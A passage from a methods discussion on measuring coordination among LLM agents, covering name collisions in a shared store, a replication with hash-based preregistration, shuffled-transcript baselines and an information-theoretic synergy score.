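An agent can also read another's entry by accident. In the world described above, the two agents with tasks of their own both had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answer as "eighth_term". The second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The agent that had saved 52 then read 77, noted that it was wrong and submitted 52. This counts as reading another agent's entry by the study's main measure, although it helped nobody.

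Such collisions can account for most of a result. In one set of runs, GPT-5 nano agents read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 worlds without listing the store's contents. Many had saved an entry under a common name such as "calc" or "temp", and another agent had since replaced it. When the researchers excluded entries under names the reader had used itself, 2 of the 17 worlds remained. A coder who labels uptake from an action log needs a similar rule.

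### A second researcher and locked files

The second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original software or its results, and ran it first with newly written prompts and then with the original ones. With the original prompts, most models behaved much as before, but the share of worlds in which GPT-5.4 mini agents read one another's entries was 28 percentage points lower.

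The replication also showed that the software can affect the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before its command. The second researcher's first program rejected such replies, which excluded all 50 of the model's worlds. The original program would have accepted nearly all of them. With the new prompts, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 41 worlds but jointly succeeded in only 13. The new wording may have contributed to this drop, but so may the model's different reasoning setting.

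To keep themselves from adjusting the analysis to fit the results, both researchers fixed the design before a set of runs and sent each other a hash of their files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. They later exchanged hashes of their results before sharing the results themselves. This is a form of preregistration, in which researchers commit to a design and analysis before they see the outcome.

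Contrary to the plan, the researcher who ran the original software produced much of the main data after seeing some early figures from the replication. The study discloses this, and it doesn't affect the tests of the private store and the clause, which both researchers locked in the right order. Locking also can't correct a poor design. If both researchers had kept the clause in every prompt, they could have replicated the result perfectly without learning how much it depended on the clause.

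It would make sense for a study of dialogue to lock the prompts, the codebook, the rules for excluding runs and the planned comparisons. Researchers should also publish the complete prompts, including tool descriptions and automatic notices, so that others can look for phrases with unintended effects.

### Comparison with shuffled transcripts

Even without a prompt to cooperate, agents may appear to respond to each other when they are only responding to the same task. Researchers can test for this by combining messages from separate runs. If the combined messages fit together as well as those from a real conversation, the fit in the real conversation is not evidence that the agents adapted to each other.

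In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it. Human partners gradually agree on short names for the shapes, such as "the dinosaur". The researchers compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. They then built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs that had described the same shape at a similar stage of the game, matching the number of turns and the outcome as closely as possible.

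People's words overlapped more with their real partners' words than with those of strangers in artificial pairs, and the difference grew over time. The agents' words overlapped almost completely, but just as much in the artificial pairs as in the real ones. The agents used similar descriptions because they were the same model looking at the same shapes. A coder who saw only the real pairs could easily have mistaken the shared wording for mutual adaptation.

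The same method would work for role negotiation. Researchers could pair each proposal with a reply from another run of the same task, mix these pairs with real ones and have coders label them all without knowing which are which. Suppose coders find an acceptance in 60 of 100 real pairs and 45 of 100 shuffled ones. Many of the replies would then look like acceptances whatever the proposal. In the invented Lapland transcript, C's "Great plan, team! I'll handle the missing readings" would fit many other plans, but B's request to take the dates instead of the duplicates makes sense only if the plan had assigned B the duplicates.

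Shuffled pairs need careful matching, because a wrong name or file would reveal that they had been shuffled. The comparison can also hide real cooperation. If agents in every run sensibly accept the same division of work, their replies will fit proposals from other runs as well as those from their own. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison as a diagnostic check, not a causal test.

### Measuring synergy without reading the words

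Riedl's number-guessing experiment offers a check that doesn't depend on dialogue at all, since his agents could not communicate. He measured synergy, meaning information that the group provides together but its members do not provide separately. The calculation uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. One of his scores is

synergy score = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; group's error next round)

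If two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's next error depends only on whether their guesses differ, neither guess alone gives any information about that error, but the two together determine it. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If the agents instead always make the same guess, and that guess determines the next error, each agent's guess provides the whole bit and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative score therefore doesn't prove that agents failed to coordinate, because the score also falls when agents provide the same information. Riedl also used scores for pairs and groups of three to get around this problem.

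Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled guesses and from simple simulated agents that follow the feedback without considering anyone else. Typical scores were above the shuffled baseline for all three kinds of prompt. But on the score described above, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test that about 5% would pass by chance. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so a researcher could hardly use the score to tell whether one particular group had coordinated. Some of the other results changed with the choice of baseline and with how finely Riedl divided the guesses.

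The experiment is not evidence of unprompted cooperation either, because even the plainest prompt told each agent to "help your group" reach the number. The most elaborate prompt also asked each agent to adjust its guess to complement the others. The method could still be useful with prompts that contain no such hints.

Researchers could apply it to agents' logged actions, such as how many tests each agent runs at each step, and compare the result with the coded dialogue. If the messages contain a lot of role negotiation but the actions are no more complementary than in shuffled data, the negotiation may have had little effect. This would require long runs, because the estimates are unreliable with few steps.

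A high score would also need interpretation. In Riedl's experiment, neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents have in common) predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance between shared goals and complementary roles. Two agents that keep undoing each other's edits might also be predictable only as a pair, so someone would still have to look at what they did.
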